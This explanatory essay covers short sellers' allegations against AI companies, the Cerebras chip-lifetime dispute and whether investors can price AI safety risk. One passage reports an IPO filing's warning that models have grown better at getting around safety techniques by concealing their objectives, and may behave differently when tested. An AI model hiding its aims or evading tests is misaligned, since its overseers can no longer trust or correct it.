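Prosecutors or courts may treat a quick exit as suspicious even when the author has disclosed it. Edwin Dorsey, who formerly published the newsletter The Bear Cave and watched most of the trial, came away thinking that the government dislikes the whole practice of taking a large position, publishing and exiting quickly. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict would scare short sellers "into silence". An investigation can ruin a small firm even if it never leads to charges, so a vague rule may deter people who would have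 won in court.

Hindenburg's closure is weak evidence of such an effect. Its founder, Nate Anderson, announced it in January 2025, after Left's indictment but well before the conviction. In a letter quoted by Accounting Today's *Fraud verdict deals blow to short sellers' dwindling ranks*, Anderson blamed the intensity of the work, which had come "at the cost of missing a lot of the rest of the world". Other activists, including Culper, have kept publishing. The verdict's full effect will be hard to measure, because nobody can count the investigations that short sellers decided not to begin.

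A minimum holding period would probably do more harm than the verdict. Some critics have proposed requiring anyone who publishes market-moving research to hold their position for ten days. Stice-Lawrence and colleagues point out that other traders would then know the short seller couldn't close the position, which would invite a squeeze. The rule would catch some manipulators, but it would also make honest research riskier. Requiring authors to disclose their trading plans would give readers most of the same protection without forcing anyone to keep a position.

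### How to judge a short report

The best sign that a short seller's report is reliable is evidence that a reader can check without trusting the author. A report on an AI chipmaker might include a customer's records showing that it returned 400 of 1,000 chips within a year. If the records are genuine, it doesn't matter whether the author closed the short position the afternoon the report was published. An anonymous former employee's "serious concerns" about quality are much weaker evidence, because the reader can't tell what the employee saw or what the author left out.

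It helps to separate what the author documented from what the author inferred. In the Insulet article, the sealed court papers were a fact, the settlement was a reasonable guess, and the payoff was a further guess. A report can contain dozens of accurate facts and still depend on one weak inference. Readers should also look for an obvious innocent explanation. If customers returned more of a chipmaker's chips because it sold three times as many, a careful author would say so and give the failure rate.

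The author's identity and finances matter most when readers can't check the evidence. A named author with a long record has more to lose from a false report than someone writing under a new pseudonym, although some authors have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employer who would fire them. Authors should disclose whether they plan to close their short position immediately after publishing, because a dramatic price target means little if they intend to do so after a 5% fall. They should also disclose whether anyone else paid for the research or saw it early.

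Trading before publication is harder to interpret. Fenwick lists a sudden rise in short interest just before a report as a warning sign of manipulation, but Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas found that heavy shorting was a sign of a stronger case. Buying put options that expire within days is more suspicious, because they pay off only if the price falls almost immediately. An author who expects a fraud to collapse over the next year would have little reason to buy them.

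The company's reply can also help. If a report alleges that customers returned 40% of a company's chips, the company could publish its return figures or let an independent engineer examine them. A reply that discusses only the short seller's profits, even accurately, does not answer the allegation.

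## What have short sellers found at AI companies?

Short sellers have accused AI companies of inventing customers, hiding accounting problems and selling hardware that wears out too soon. The table lists eight of the best-known cases. Seven began with short reports, and the eighth, the argument over how fast AI chips lose value, took place mostly in interviews and on social media. Because the cases aren't a random sample, they can't be used to estimate short sellers' success rate in AI.

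| Company and short seller | Main allegation | Main evidence | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLearningEngines (Hindenburg, 2024) | Fake partners and revenue | Company filings, an undisclosed related company | Bankrupt within four months |
| Super Micro (Hindenburg, 2024) | Accounting manipulation, undisclosed family dealings | Interviews with former employees and customers | Auditor resigned, but no restatement |
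| C3.ai (Spruce Point, 2022; Kerrisdale, 2023) | Weak growth, misleading accounts | Published accounts | Growth slowed, but no restatement |
| Applied Digital (Wolfpack, 2023) | Move into AI was mostly hype | Its history in bitcoin hosting, its facilities | Won large AI leases |
| AppLovin (several, 2025) | Advertising results came from misused data, not better AI | Analysis of its software, advertisers' data | SEC inquiry reported, company denies the claims |
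| Large buyers of AI chips (Chanos and Burry, 2025) | Profits too high because chips lose value faster than the accounts assume | Published accounting policies | Unresolved |
| Nvidia (Culper, May 2026) | China drove over 20% of a year's compute revenue | Estimate of indirect sales | Unresolved |
| Cerebras (Culper, October 2026) | Chips last only 1.5 to 2.5 years | Users' reports, an employee, company filings | Unresolved |

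### Two reports in one week

Hindenburg published both reports in the last week of August 2024. The smaller target, iLearningEngines, sold employee training software and called itself an "early pioneer in enterprise AI". It had gone public that April by merging with a listed shell company. iLearningEngines claimed more than 1,000 business customers, but Hindenburg said it had "no obvious industry presence" and had lied to the SEC about its partners and revenue (Schwartz, 2024, *Short seller Hindenburg takes aim at AI hype, sinks two companies’ stocks*). Hindenburg traced most of the reported revenue and costs to a related company that iLearningEngines hadn't named.

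iLearningEngines said the report was misleading and promised a fuller reply. In November it told investors not to rely on its past accounts, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Hindenburg had predicted that it wouldn't remain a public company for long. This is the clearest success of the eight, and Hindenburg didn't need to test any software to achieve it, since 1,000 business customers ought to leave plenty of traces.

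Super Micro, which builds servers for AI chips, had real customers and was worth around $35 billion before Hindenburg's report. Hindenburg alleged that the company was manipulating its accounts, had rehired executives involved in an earlier accounting scandal, and had undisclosed dealings with companies owned by the chief executive's brother. Former staff told Hindenburg that the company had pushed salespeople to ship defective products to meet quotas. Super Micro's chief executive said the report contained false or inaccurate statements. The day after the report, the company announced that its annual accounts would be late. That announcement probably caused part of the 26% fall in the share price that Schwartz reports.

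Super Micro's auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned in October 2024, saying it was unwilling to be associated with the accounts management had prepared. It had first raised concerns in July, before Hindenburg published. A committee set up by the board then found no evidence of misconduct by managers or directors, although it recommended replacing the finance chief. When Super Micro filed its overdue accounts in February 2025, it admitted weaknesses in its financial controls but didn't restate earlier results. The evidence therefore supports Hindenburg's criticism of the company's governance more than its allegation of manipulation. Neither the committee's findings nor the accounts settled whether staff had shipped defective products.

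The report was also less one-sided than many. Hindenburg acknowledged that demand for AI hardware could bring Super Micro "meteoric growth" and cited analysts who expected the company's revenue to rise by 87% in 2025.

### Reports that events did not bear out

C3.ai, formerly C3 Energy and then C3 IoT, sells AI software to large companies. In February 2022, Spruce Point Capital questioned its growth prospects and its dependence on one customer, the oil services company Baker Hughes. C3.ai's revenue grew 38% in the year ending April 2022, but only about 6% the following year. The company attributed much of the slowdown to a switch to usage-based pricing. Spruce Point was right about the direction of growth, though many software companies were struggling at the time.

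Kerrisdale Capital went further in April 2023, arguing in a letter to C3.ai's auditor, Deloitte, that the company was recording revenue from Baker Hughes well before billing for it. Kerrisdale also said C3.ai inflated its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product, by classifying some of the costs of serving customers as other expenses. The shares fell 26% in a day. C3.ai accused Kerrisdale of trying to lower the share price for profit. Kerrisdale did have a financial interest in a lower price, but the accusation didn't answer the accounting questions. Deloitte approved the next annual accounts, and C3.ai didn't restate the earlier ones. The sharp drop in C3.ai's revenue in 2025 doesn't show that the 2023 accounts were wrong.

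Wolfpack Research was more clearly wrong about Applied Digital. The company used to run data centres for bitcoin miners, and in 2023 it announced it would also host AI computing. That July, Wolfpack argued that the change was mostly a way to promote the stock. Its doubts were reasonable, because AI chips need much better cooling and network connections than bitcoin machines do, and many companies were adding AI to their plans that year. But in June 2025 the AI cloud company CoreWeave signed leases with Applied Digital worth about $7 billion over 15 years, and the first building opened later that year.

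Wolfpack was partly right. Applied Digital had also started renting out its own AI chips, and in 2025 it decided to sell that business. But an investor who shorted the stock in July 2023 and held the position until late 2025 would have lost heavily, because the share price more than doubled. Wolfpack's main mistake was apparently to treat the company's inexperience as evidence that it couldn't build what it had promised.

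### Where did AppLovin's results come from?

AppLovin places advertisements in mobile apps and credits much of its growth to an AI system called AXON that decides which advertisement each person sees. In February 2025, Culper and another short seller, Fuzzy Panda, alleged that the growth came from questionable practices. Culper said that AppLovin used permissions on people's phones to install apps they hadn't really agreed to. In March, Muddy Waters alleged that AppLovin broke other platforms' rules by collecting their user identifiers, and that this helped it show advertisements to people who were already likely to buy.

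Muddy Waters estimated that only 25% to 35% of the online shopping sales AppLovin took credit for were additional, meaning they would not have happened without the advertisement. For example, if 100 people buy shoes after seeing an advertisement, but 70 would have bought them anyway, only 30 of the sales are additional, even if the advertising system counts all 100. The allegation is unusually easy to test because an advertiser can withhold its advertisement from a random group of users and compare their purchases with those of users who weren't excluded. However, each test covers only one advertiser's campaign.

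AppLovin's chief executive, Adam Foroughi, called the short reports "littered with inaccuracies", according to Axios' *"Big Short" investor's challenge signals shift in Wall Street's AI romance*. The SEC inquiry reportedly concerns how the company collects data, so it may never address whether AXON works as well as AppLovin says. A company could break data rules and still have an excellent advertising model. Institutional Investor reported that by late November 2026 the shares were about 6% higher than when Culper first published, but the rise doesn't show where the company's results come from.

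Axios also mentions research that found a company's insiders sell more of their shares after it blames short sellers. This is a reason to treat angry denials cautiously, though executives sell shares for many reasons.

### How fast do AI chips lose value?

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years in which it expects to use it. This yearly expense is called depreciation. Suppose a company spends $12 billion on AI chips and earns $5 billion a year from them before depreciation:

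| | Six-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation each year | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Reported profit each year | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Value left in the accounts after three years | $6 billion | $0 |

If a company pays $12 billion for chips and assumes they will last six years, but they are worthless after three, it overstates its profit by $2 billion a year for three years and must then write off the remaining $6 billion at once. A company that buys more chips every year can report inflated profits for longer, because its new purchases are larger than its old ones.

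Jim Chanos, the short seller who bet against Enron before it collapsed, argued in 2025 that companies such as CoreWeave would look much less profitable if they depreciated their chips faster. That November, Michael Burry, the fund manager who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, made the broader accusation that large technology companies were understating depreciation. AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) quotes him calling the practice "Fraud". Burry put the useful life of AI chips at two to three years and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

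Burry's calculation is simple once a chip's useful life is assumed, so the dispute is about that assumption. A chip can stop being worth using because it breaks, or because newer chips do the same work with so much less electricity that nobody wants it. Nvidia replied that its customers assume a life of four to six years because the chips last that long, and that many chips it sold in 2020 were still in active use. CoreWeave's chief executive said that when a contract for a large group of Nvidia H100s ended, the company rented them out again at within 5% of the original price. This is good evidence against a two-year life for those chips, but weaker evidence about year six, especially because chips were scarce at the time.

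A bad estimate is not enough to support Burry's charge of fraud. Within weeks of each other in early 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, and Amazon shortened that of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Both companies know their equipment far better than any short seller does, and they still moved their estimates in opposite directions, so honest disagreement seems at least as likely as deception. Investors can also read the assumed lives in the accounts and redo the calculation, which they couldn't do with a hidden liability or an invented customer.

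The size of Burry's bets is a poor guide to his confidence. Axios reported that his fund held put options worth about $912 million against the software company Palantir and $187 million against Nvidia, but those figures are the value of the shares the options covered. Burry said the Palantir options cost only $9.2 million. The bet against Nvidia also fits awkwardly with the depreciation argument, because customers whose chips wear out quickly have to replace them sooner. The bet makes sense only if shrinking profits eventually force those customers to spend less.

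### Cerebras and the two-year chip

Culper's report of October 28, 2026, the most technical of the eight cases, concerns how long Cerebras' chip lasts. Chipmakers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many small chips. Cerebras makes one chip about 21.5 centimetres across from nearly the whole wafer, which lets data move around it very quickly. There is good outside evidence of the speed. SemiAnalysis' *cerebras faster tokens please* reports thousands of tokens (pieces of text) a second, well beyond the other AI chips in the firm's benchmarks, but a speed test can't show how long the chip lasts.

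Heat is a problem for large chips because silicon expands less than the circuit board beneath it. For a typical board and a temperature rise of 60°C, the difference in expansion is about 0.16 millimetres across a chip of Cerebras's size, compared with about 0.02 millimetres across a chip 3 centimetres wide. The electrical connections between chip and board have to absorb that movement every time the machine heats up or cools down, and repeated movement can break them.

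Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, has long presented solving this problem as one of the company's main achievements. ServerNews' *Culper Research* (2026) cites a 2018 interview in which he said Cerebras had invented a material for a connector that absorbs the expansion, solving a problem that engineers had been unable to solve for 75 years. Culper disputes this and makes four main allegations.

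Culper's most serious claim is that the chips fail after 1.5 to 2.5 years of use, according to the law firm Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman, or 1.4 to 2.3 years, according to ServerNews. Its evidence includes users who said their systems failed earlier than expected. These reports are worth investigating, but a few early failures can't establish a typical lifetime, because customers whose machines work have little reason to contact a short seller.

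What counts as a failure also matters. If a technician can restart the machine after replacing a connector, the repair costs money, but the chip has not reached the end of its life. Ordinary AI chips also fail fairly often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have a fault within a year and 18% within two, assuming no chip failed twice. If Culper is right, roughly half of Cerebras's chips would fail permanently within about two years, which would be far worse.

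Culper's second allegation is that Cerebras makes its chips run "dummy operations", calculations with no use except to keep the chips warm so that they don't crack as they cool. According to ServerNews, Culper says the CS-2 system uses 70% of its maximum power when idle, and the newer CS-3 uses 80%. Any customer with a power meter could check these figures, but the reason for them is harder to establish. Operators of ordinary AI data centres sometimes run pointless calculations too, because sudden changes in power use can disturb the electricity supply. High idle power would therefore be consistent with Culper's explanation but wouldn't prove it, or show how much the constant heat shortens a chip's life.

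Culper's third allegation is that the connector material is a forty-year-old product from another company, Paricon Technologies. Culper cites a Cerebras employee who said that an outside supplier provides it. If so, Feldman's account of its invention was misleading, and competitors might find the design easier to copy than investors thought. But a bought material can work well, so this allegation bears more on Feldman's credibility than on how long the chips last. The same is true of Culper's reminder that AMD closed Feldman's previous company, SeaMicro, a few years after buying it and wrote off $76 million.

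The fourth allegation is the easiest to check, because it concerns what Cerebras wrote in its filings. According to Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman, Culper found that Cerebras assumed a useful life of 1.5 to 3 years for its data centre equipment in early draft filings, but 3 to 5 years in its final IPO documents. Culper alleges that this change inflated the gross margin for the first half of 2026. The effect could be large. For example, if $100 million of equipment brings in $100 million of revenue a year, with $30 million of other direct costs, then a life of 2.25 years, the middle of the old range, gives annual depreciation of $44 million and a gross margin of 26%. A life of four years, the middle of the new range, cuts depreciation to $25 million and raises the margin to 45%.

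Cerebras's earlier assumption was close to the lifetime Culper now alleges for its machines, which makes the change look bad. But Cerebras may have chosen the shorter period when it had little experience with the machines, or because it expected to replace them with faster ones. It could also have learned since then that they last longer. Anyone can check the change in the filings, but Culper is inferring the motive.

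Levi & Korsinsky, another law firm, notes that Cerebras's warranties last one to two years and that, by the company's own figures, the money it set aside for warranty claims rose from about $538,000 in 2022 to $3.6 million in 2023. Revenue roughly tripled over the same period, from $24.6 million to $78.7 million, so the warranty cost rose from about 2% of revenue to almost 5%. This could mean that more machines were failing, or that Cerebras had become more cautious in its estimates. If chips failed after two years, most warranties would already have run out, so customers who had bought machines would bear the cost. Cerebras would bear it for the machines it runs itself as a cloud service, which is why the depreciation period matters.

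On the August earnings call, Feldman said it takes "millions of system hours" of use to make such machines reliable. But 2,000 machines reach two million hours in six weeks. A hundred machines would need more than two years to reach that total, and would provide much better evidence about whether the chips last two years. A table of failures by machine age would answer Culper far better than total hours.

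Neither ServerNews's account of the report nor *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) includes a reply from Cerebras to the allegations. Wheatley's article covers the company's November 12 results, which were mostly strong. Core revenue, which leaves out some accounting adjustments, rose 70% from a year earlier to $230.9 million, above the $214.7 million analysts expected. Cerebras also announced Microsoft as a customer, and its shares rose almost 18% in late trading.

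The Microsoft deal is weaker evidence against Culper than it looks. Feldman said the companies had signed it a month earlier, before Culper published, so Microsoft did not sign in spite of the report. Microsoft may well have tested the machines first, but a buyer's tests seldom last two years. Cerebras's unfilled orders also rose only from $25 billion in August to $26 billion, and Wheatley notes concerns that its recent deals are fairly small.

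The gross margin was the weak point, at 20% against the 35.7% analysts expected, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Frequently replacing failed chips would reduce the margin, but so would opening new data centres before customers fill them. Cerebras also gives large customers warrants (rights to buy its shares), and accounting rules deduct their cost from revenue. On the August call, its finance chief had projected a core margin of 60% or more in 2027. If Cerebras reaches that without changing its depreciation period again or taking large write-offs, Culper's main allegation will look much less plausible.

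By November 20 the shares had dropped to $82.67, according to Earnings Feed's *CBRS*. That erased nearly all of the gain after the results and left the shares 31% below their price just before Culper's report. Some of the fall may reflect the low margin. The two law firms' notices mostly repeat Culper's claims, so they add no independent support.

### Nvidia's sales to China

The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia tells investors how much it sells there. In a report of May 13, 2026, Culper estimated that despite the restrictions, China drove more than 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue in the financial year to January 2026, through smuggling and through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's compute revenue that year was roughly $160 billion, so the estimate implies more than $30 billion.

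"Driven by China" could cover both illegal and legal sales. Smuggling chips breaks US law, but a data centre in Malaysia could buy chips legally and rent the computing power to a Chinese company. Nvidia could then accurately report the sale as Malaysian even though the demand came from China. Investors might care about both kinds of sale, since new rules could end either, but only smuggled chips would be evidence of a crime. To check the total, an outsider would need to know who uses the chips, and Nvidia may not know that for chips it sells through other companies.

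Ivan Cosovic, the founder of Breakout Point, told Institutional Investor that Culper builds its cases on trade records, company filings and links between companies. Such documents can be strong evidence about individual shipments, but extrapolating from them to a fifth of Nvidia's compute revenue requires many assumptions. Nvidia's shares rose on the day of the report. By November 23 they were more than 25% lower, but that fall followed revelations about its chief executive and doesn't confirm the estimate.

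### What the allegations are about

Of the eight cases, three are mainly about accounting (Super Micro, C3.ai and chip depreciation), two are about customers or sales (iLearningEngines and Nvidia), and three are about what a company's technology or facilities can do (Applied Digital, AppLovin and Cerebras). None is about a safety claim. Some cases fit more than one group. For example, Culper's report on Cerebras also covers accounting, and Hindenburg's report on Super Micro includes the claim about defective products.

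The only allegation clearly confirmed was about iLearningEngines' customers and revenue, which short sellers know how to check. Of the three allegations about capability, two are unresolved, and events have gone against the main argument of the third, made by Wolfpack. These three cases suggest that capability allegations take longer to settle, since a bankruptcy or restatement can expose false revenue within months, but no similar event exposes an overrated advertising model. Three cases are far too few to show that short sellers are bad at judging technology.

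### Who exposed AI washing?

US authorities have also punished or charged companies and founders for exaggerating their AI. Short sellers played no known part in exposing the four cases below.

| Company | Claim | What the authorities said | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Used clients' data in its AI | It had never done so | SEC examiners |
| Presto Automation, which sells ordering systems to restaurants | Its AI replaced people taking drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Its own later filings, publicised by Bloomberg |
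| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed customers' purchases | Workers overseas completed them | The Information, a news site |
| Joonko, a recruitment company | Many customers and growing revenue | Its founder had invented customers and revenue | An investor |

The case against Delphia depended on the SEC's legal power to inspect the records of registered investment advisers. During an examination in 2021, the company admitted that it hadn't used clients' data as advertised. It kept making similar claims, which helps explain the 2024 penalty. An outsider reading Delphia's website would have had almost no way to discover the problem.

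Presto was listed on the Nasdaq, so short sellers could in principle have bet against it. Presto disclosed in its 2023 filings that workers in places such as the Philippines helped with most orders, and Bloomberg reported this that December. The SEC was already investigating, though the reason it began isn't public. In January 2025 the agency found that Presto had misled investors, but it imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor financial condition.

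Nate and Joonko were private, so nobody could easily have shorted them. The Information reported in 2022 that people were doing much of the work that Nate attributed to AI. Prosecutors charged Nate's founder in April 2025, alleging that the automation rate was effectively zero and that the founder had raised more than $40 million with false claims. Nate's investors had good reason to check the technology, but evidently most didn't check it well enough. They could have asked to watch a few hundred purchases go through and see who was working at the time.

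Like short sellers, investors have money at stake, but those who can question a founder directly can sometimes do better. According to the SEC, an investor in Joonko confronted the founder about the company's claims, and the founder admitted to providing false bank statements and forged contracts. By then Joonko had raised at least $21 million.

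## Can investors judge claims about AI safety?

Weak safety in an AI model is harder for investors to notice than a slow AI chip. Customers soon find out if a chip runs too slowly, and so do analysts who talk to them. If a developer says it has tested whether its model would deceive people, the evidence is in test records that the developer keeps. An investor can try the product, but a week of good behaviour reveals little about what the model does for millions of other users.

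Even the developer may not be sure that its models are safe. Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing of October 26, 2026 that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Its ability to measure whether the models behave as intended "may decline as a result", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Claude also does a growing part of Anthropic's safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could undermine the work meant to catch it. Even an investor with full access to the test results would have to decide how far to trust the tests, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Accountants rarely have this problem with financial records.

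### Who pays for a disaster

A well-informed investor might still have little reason to care about safety, because most of the harm could fall on other people. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $2 trillion of damage. The victims could recover only $50 billion from the company, perhaps because they can't prove that its model caused the rest of the damage, or because the company has no more cash.

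expected harm = 1% × $2 trillion = $20 billion a year

expected cost to shareholders = 1% × $50 billion = $0.5 billion a year

The shareholders' cost is 0.05% of the company's value, or 5 cents on a $100 share. Economists call the other $19.5 billion an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the business.

Now suppose the company says it has halved the risk. If that is true, the expected harm falls by $10 billion a year, but shareholders save only $250 million. If the safeguards cost $1 billion a year, shareholders are $750 million a year worse off, even though the safeguards prevent ten times as much harm as they cost. An investor who cares only about returns has little reason to check the company's claim and might prefer it to be false.

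The result depends heavily on what the disaster does to the company. If the risk recurs every year, an expected annual cost of $0.5 billion is worth about $5 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. That is 0.5% of the company's value, and technology shares often move by more than that in a day. But the example counts only compensation. A developer that caused $2 trillion of damage might also lose its customers or its permission to operate. If the disaster wiped out the company, the expected cost to shareholders would be $10 billion a year, and the recurring risk would take roughly a tenth off the value of the shares. Investors would have good reason to study a risk of that size, but they would still bear only half of the expected harm, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

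Insurers could in principle fill some of the gap. A fire insurer inspects a factory because it will have to pay if the factory burns down. However, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders do bear smaller costs. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has agreed to some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

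Pension funds that own shares in thousands of companies have a broader interest in safety, because a $2 trillion disaster would damage many of their other holdings. But they have little influence over safety at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share, held by a company that the co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The filing also describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people its conduct affects. This allows the directors to spend more on safety than would be profitable, but gives outside shareholders no way to check that they do.

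### A bet nobody can collect

A short seller who thinks a developer will cause a catastrophe also can't profit unless they survive it, the broker and the stock exchange keep working, and money is still worth something afterwards. If AI killed everyone, cash would be as worthless as the shares, so a trader who expects extinction gains nothing by selling shares for cash. The share price therefore reflects only the futures in which people can still spend money.

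This helps explain how investors could pay so much for Anthropic even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Buyers may think Amodei is wrong, or they may agree with him and buy the shares for their value in the other 75% to 90% of cases.

Even a disaster that leaves markets intact is hard to bet on if it is unlikely. A trader who shorts $100,000 of shares, and thinks they have a 1% chance each year of becoming worthless, would expect to gain an average of $1,000 a year from this. A fee of more than 1% a year to borrow the shares would exceed that gain, and the trader would also lose money whenever the shares rose. Put options limit the loss, but most expire within about three years, and the buyer needs a seller who can still pay after the disaster.

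Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have argued, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, that people can also bet on catastrophe by saving less and borrowing more. Someone who expects the world to end in ten years has little reason to save for retirement and good reason to borrow money and spend it now. If enough people did this, interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish took the low long-term rates of the time as a sign that markets expected neither extinction nor extremely fast growth from AI in the near future.

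The argument from interest rates is a fair objection to the idea that markets can't reflect extinction risk at all. But banks limit how much people can borrow, and few people would change their savings plans over a risk they can't measure. Interest rates also apply to the whole economy, so they can't show whether one developer's safety tests are better than another's.

### Share prices after smaller failures

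Courts and stock exchanges keep operating after most safety failures, so a short seller who foresees one can profit. If a product injures people, the company may have to recall it, pay damages or win back customers, which can lower its share price.

Investors react to accidents in other industries. In *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (2010), Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Marie-Aude Laguna studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value over two days, and more when people died or toxic chemicals escaped. Investors could evidently tell how serious an accident was after it happened, but the study doesn't show whether they could identify the dangerous plants beforehand, which judging a safety claim requires.

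There is much less research on share prices after AI incidents, partly because the best-known specialist developers were not publicly traded until 2026. Individual cases give a rough idea of how investors react.

| Event | Share price that day | S&P 500 that day |
|---|---|---|
| Google's advertisement for its Bard chatbot contains a factual error (Alphabet, February 2023) | −7.7% | −1.1% |
| Aftermath of Google pausing Gemini's images of people (Alphabet, February 2024) | −4.4% | −0.4% |
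| Recall of about 2 million cars over Autopilot's safeguards (Tesla, December 2023) | +1.0% | +1.4% |
| $243 million verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash (Tesla, August 2025) | −1.8% | −1.6% |

The two large falls came after Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope and Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures. Investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind its competitors, not about physical danger. Tesla's shares barely moved relative to the market on either day, although its two cases concerned deaths and injuries. Tesla could carry out the recall with a software update, and the verdict, which it said it would appeal, came to less than 0.03% of its market value. Four hand-picked cases can't show how investors react on average, and other news also affected the prices, but in these cases the size of the fall was a poor guide to how dangerous the failure was.

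The larger costs of a failure can take more than a year to appear. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise later admitted giving federal officials a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited cost and competition, so the accident was only part of the reason. An outside investor couldn't have seen the full video in time to bet on it, and would have had to short all of General Motors to bet against Cruise.

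Anthropic may be more exposed to a failure of this kind. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company earns a large part of its revenue from a few customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, and attracts businesses by emphasising safety. If Claude leaked one large customer's data, the leak could hurt shareholders within a quarter. Investors therefore have good reason to watch the kinds of safety that business customers care about.

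Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any leading AI developer could bring a public backlash and new rules for all of them. That risk gives its shareholders a reason to care about rivals' safety, but it also weakens the penalty for carelessness, because careful companies would share the harm from a careless company's accident.

### Do warnings of danger help to sell shares?

In mid-September 2026, the leaders of three top AI developers called for slower AI development. Michael Burry, who had already accused large technology companies of understating chip depreciation, dismissed the call as "self-serving". He argued that new restrictions would protect companies that already have money, staff and computing power from smaller competitors (Scott, *Michael Burry Makes Bold Claim About OpenAI And Anthropic*, 2026). He also thought the warnings could help the companies sell shares (IBTimes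 UK, *Michael Burry Blasts OpenAI and Anthropic Chiefs Over Doomsday Talk*, 2026). Eastmoney's *AI巨头呼吁慢节奏* (2026) adds a third motive, that the companies wanted to hide slowing growth.

A warning that a product could threaten humanity does imply that the product is powerful, which appeals to investors. The timing also partly supports Burry. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) points out that within the same two weeks in June, each company called for a global slowdown, released a new flagship model and filed for an IPO.

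The other evidence for these motives is weaker. OpenAI had put off its 2026 listing by the time Burry spoke, so it had no immediate share sale to promote. Growth had slowed at Anthropic, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter revenue still rose 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. Few companies would feel the need to hide growth that fast.

Anthropic's filing is a better test, because if the company's warnings were mainly meant to sell shares, they should have featured heavily in the document used to sell them. Mowshowitz read it closely and concluded that Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz is much more worried about AI than most investors, which may affect this judgement. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary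 risks*, called the same filing's risk factors the "wildest" in IPO history.

The risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, but its length doesn't settle the disagreement. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400. Burry could also reply that the publicity had already taken effect before the lawyers wrote the prospectus.

Some of Anthropic's positions have also hurt its business. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or switch to competitors. A company that treated safety purely as advertising would probably have given in, although the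 refusal also brought good publicity. The refusal is weaker evidence that Anthropic is sincere about extinction risk, because the dispute was about how people use the models.

Some of the warnings come from people with less to gain. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that an Anthropic researcher quit before the IPO and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". Departing employees may still own shares, but frightening the public is unlikely to raise their value.

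Even if Burry is right about the companies' motives, the danger could be real. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from warning people about fires, but the fires are real. Burry may partly agree. TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026) reports that, around the start of October, he hoped for a market crash that would stop both IPOs "for the benefit of humanity". *L'investisseur Michael Burry affirme qu'il serait bénéfique pour l'humanité qu'un krach boursier* reports that he called billions in wasted capital a lesser evil than creating Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the Terminator films. It is hard to tell how serious the comparison was.

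Short sellers make a living by distrusting what companies say about themselves. This skepticism helps them spot exaggerated claims, but it can also lead them to underestimate risks. Someone who agreed with Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs in 2024 that AI wasn't designed to solve complex problems would have had little reason to fear AI-assisted hacking. Two years later, Anthropic told investors that criminals had already used AI to find vulnerabilities and evade detection in major cyberattacks.

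A sceptic can also be right that a company's shares are overpriced but wrong about how dangerous its AI is. A model that loses money on every customer can still help someone attack a power grid. Ignoring that danger would cost the sceptic very little, since an investor in the earlier example who treats the 1% risk as zero misses an expected cost of only 0.05% of the company's value each year.

### When a safety statement creates liability

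Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act, investors who buy shares in an IPO can sue if the registration statement misled them about a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the underwriting banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. This gives the banks a reason to question safety claims before the sale, but they don't publish what they find. For statements made elsewhere, such as in interviews, investors usually have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it.

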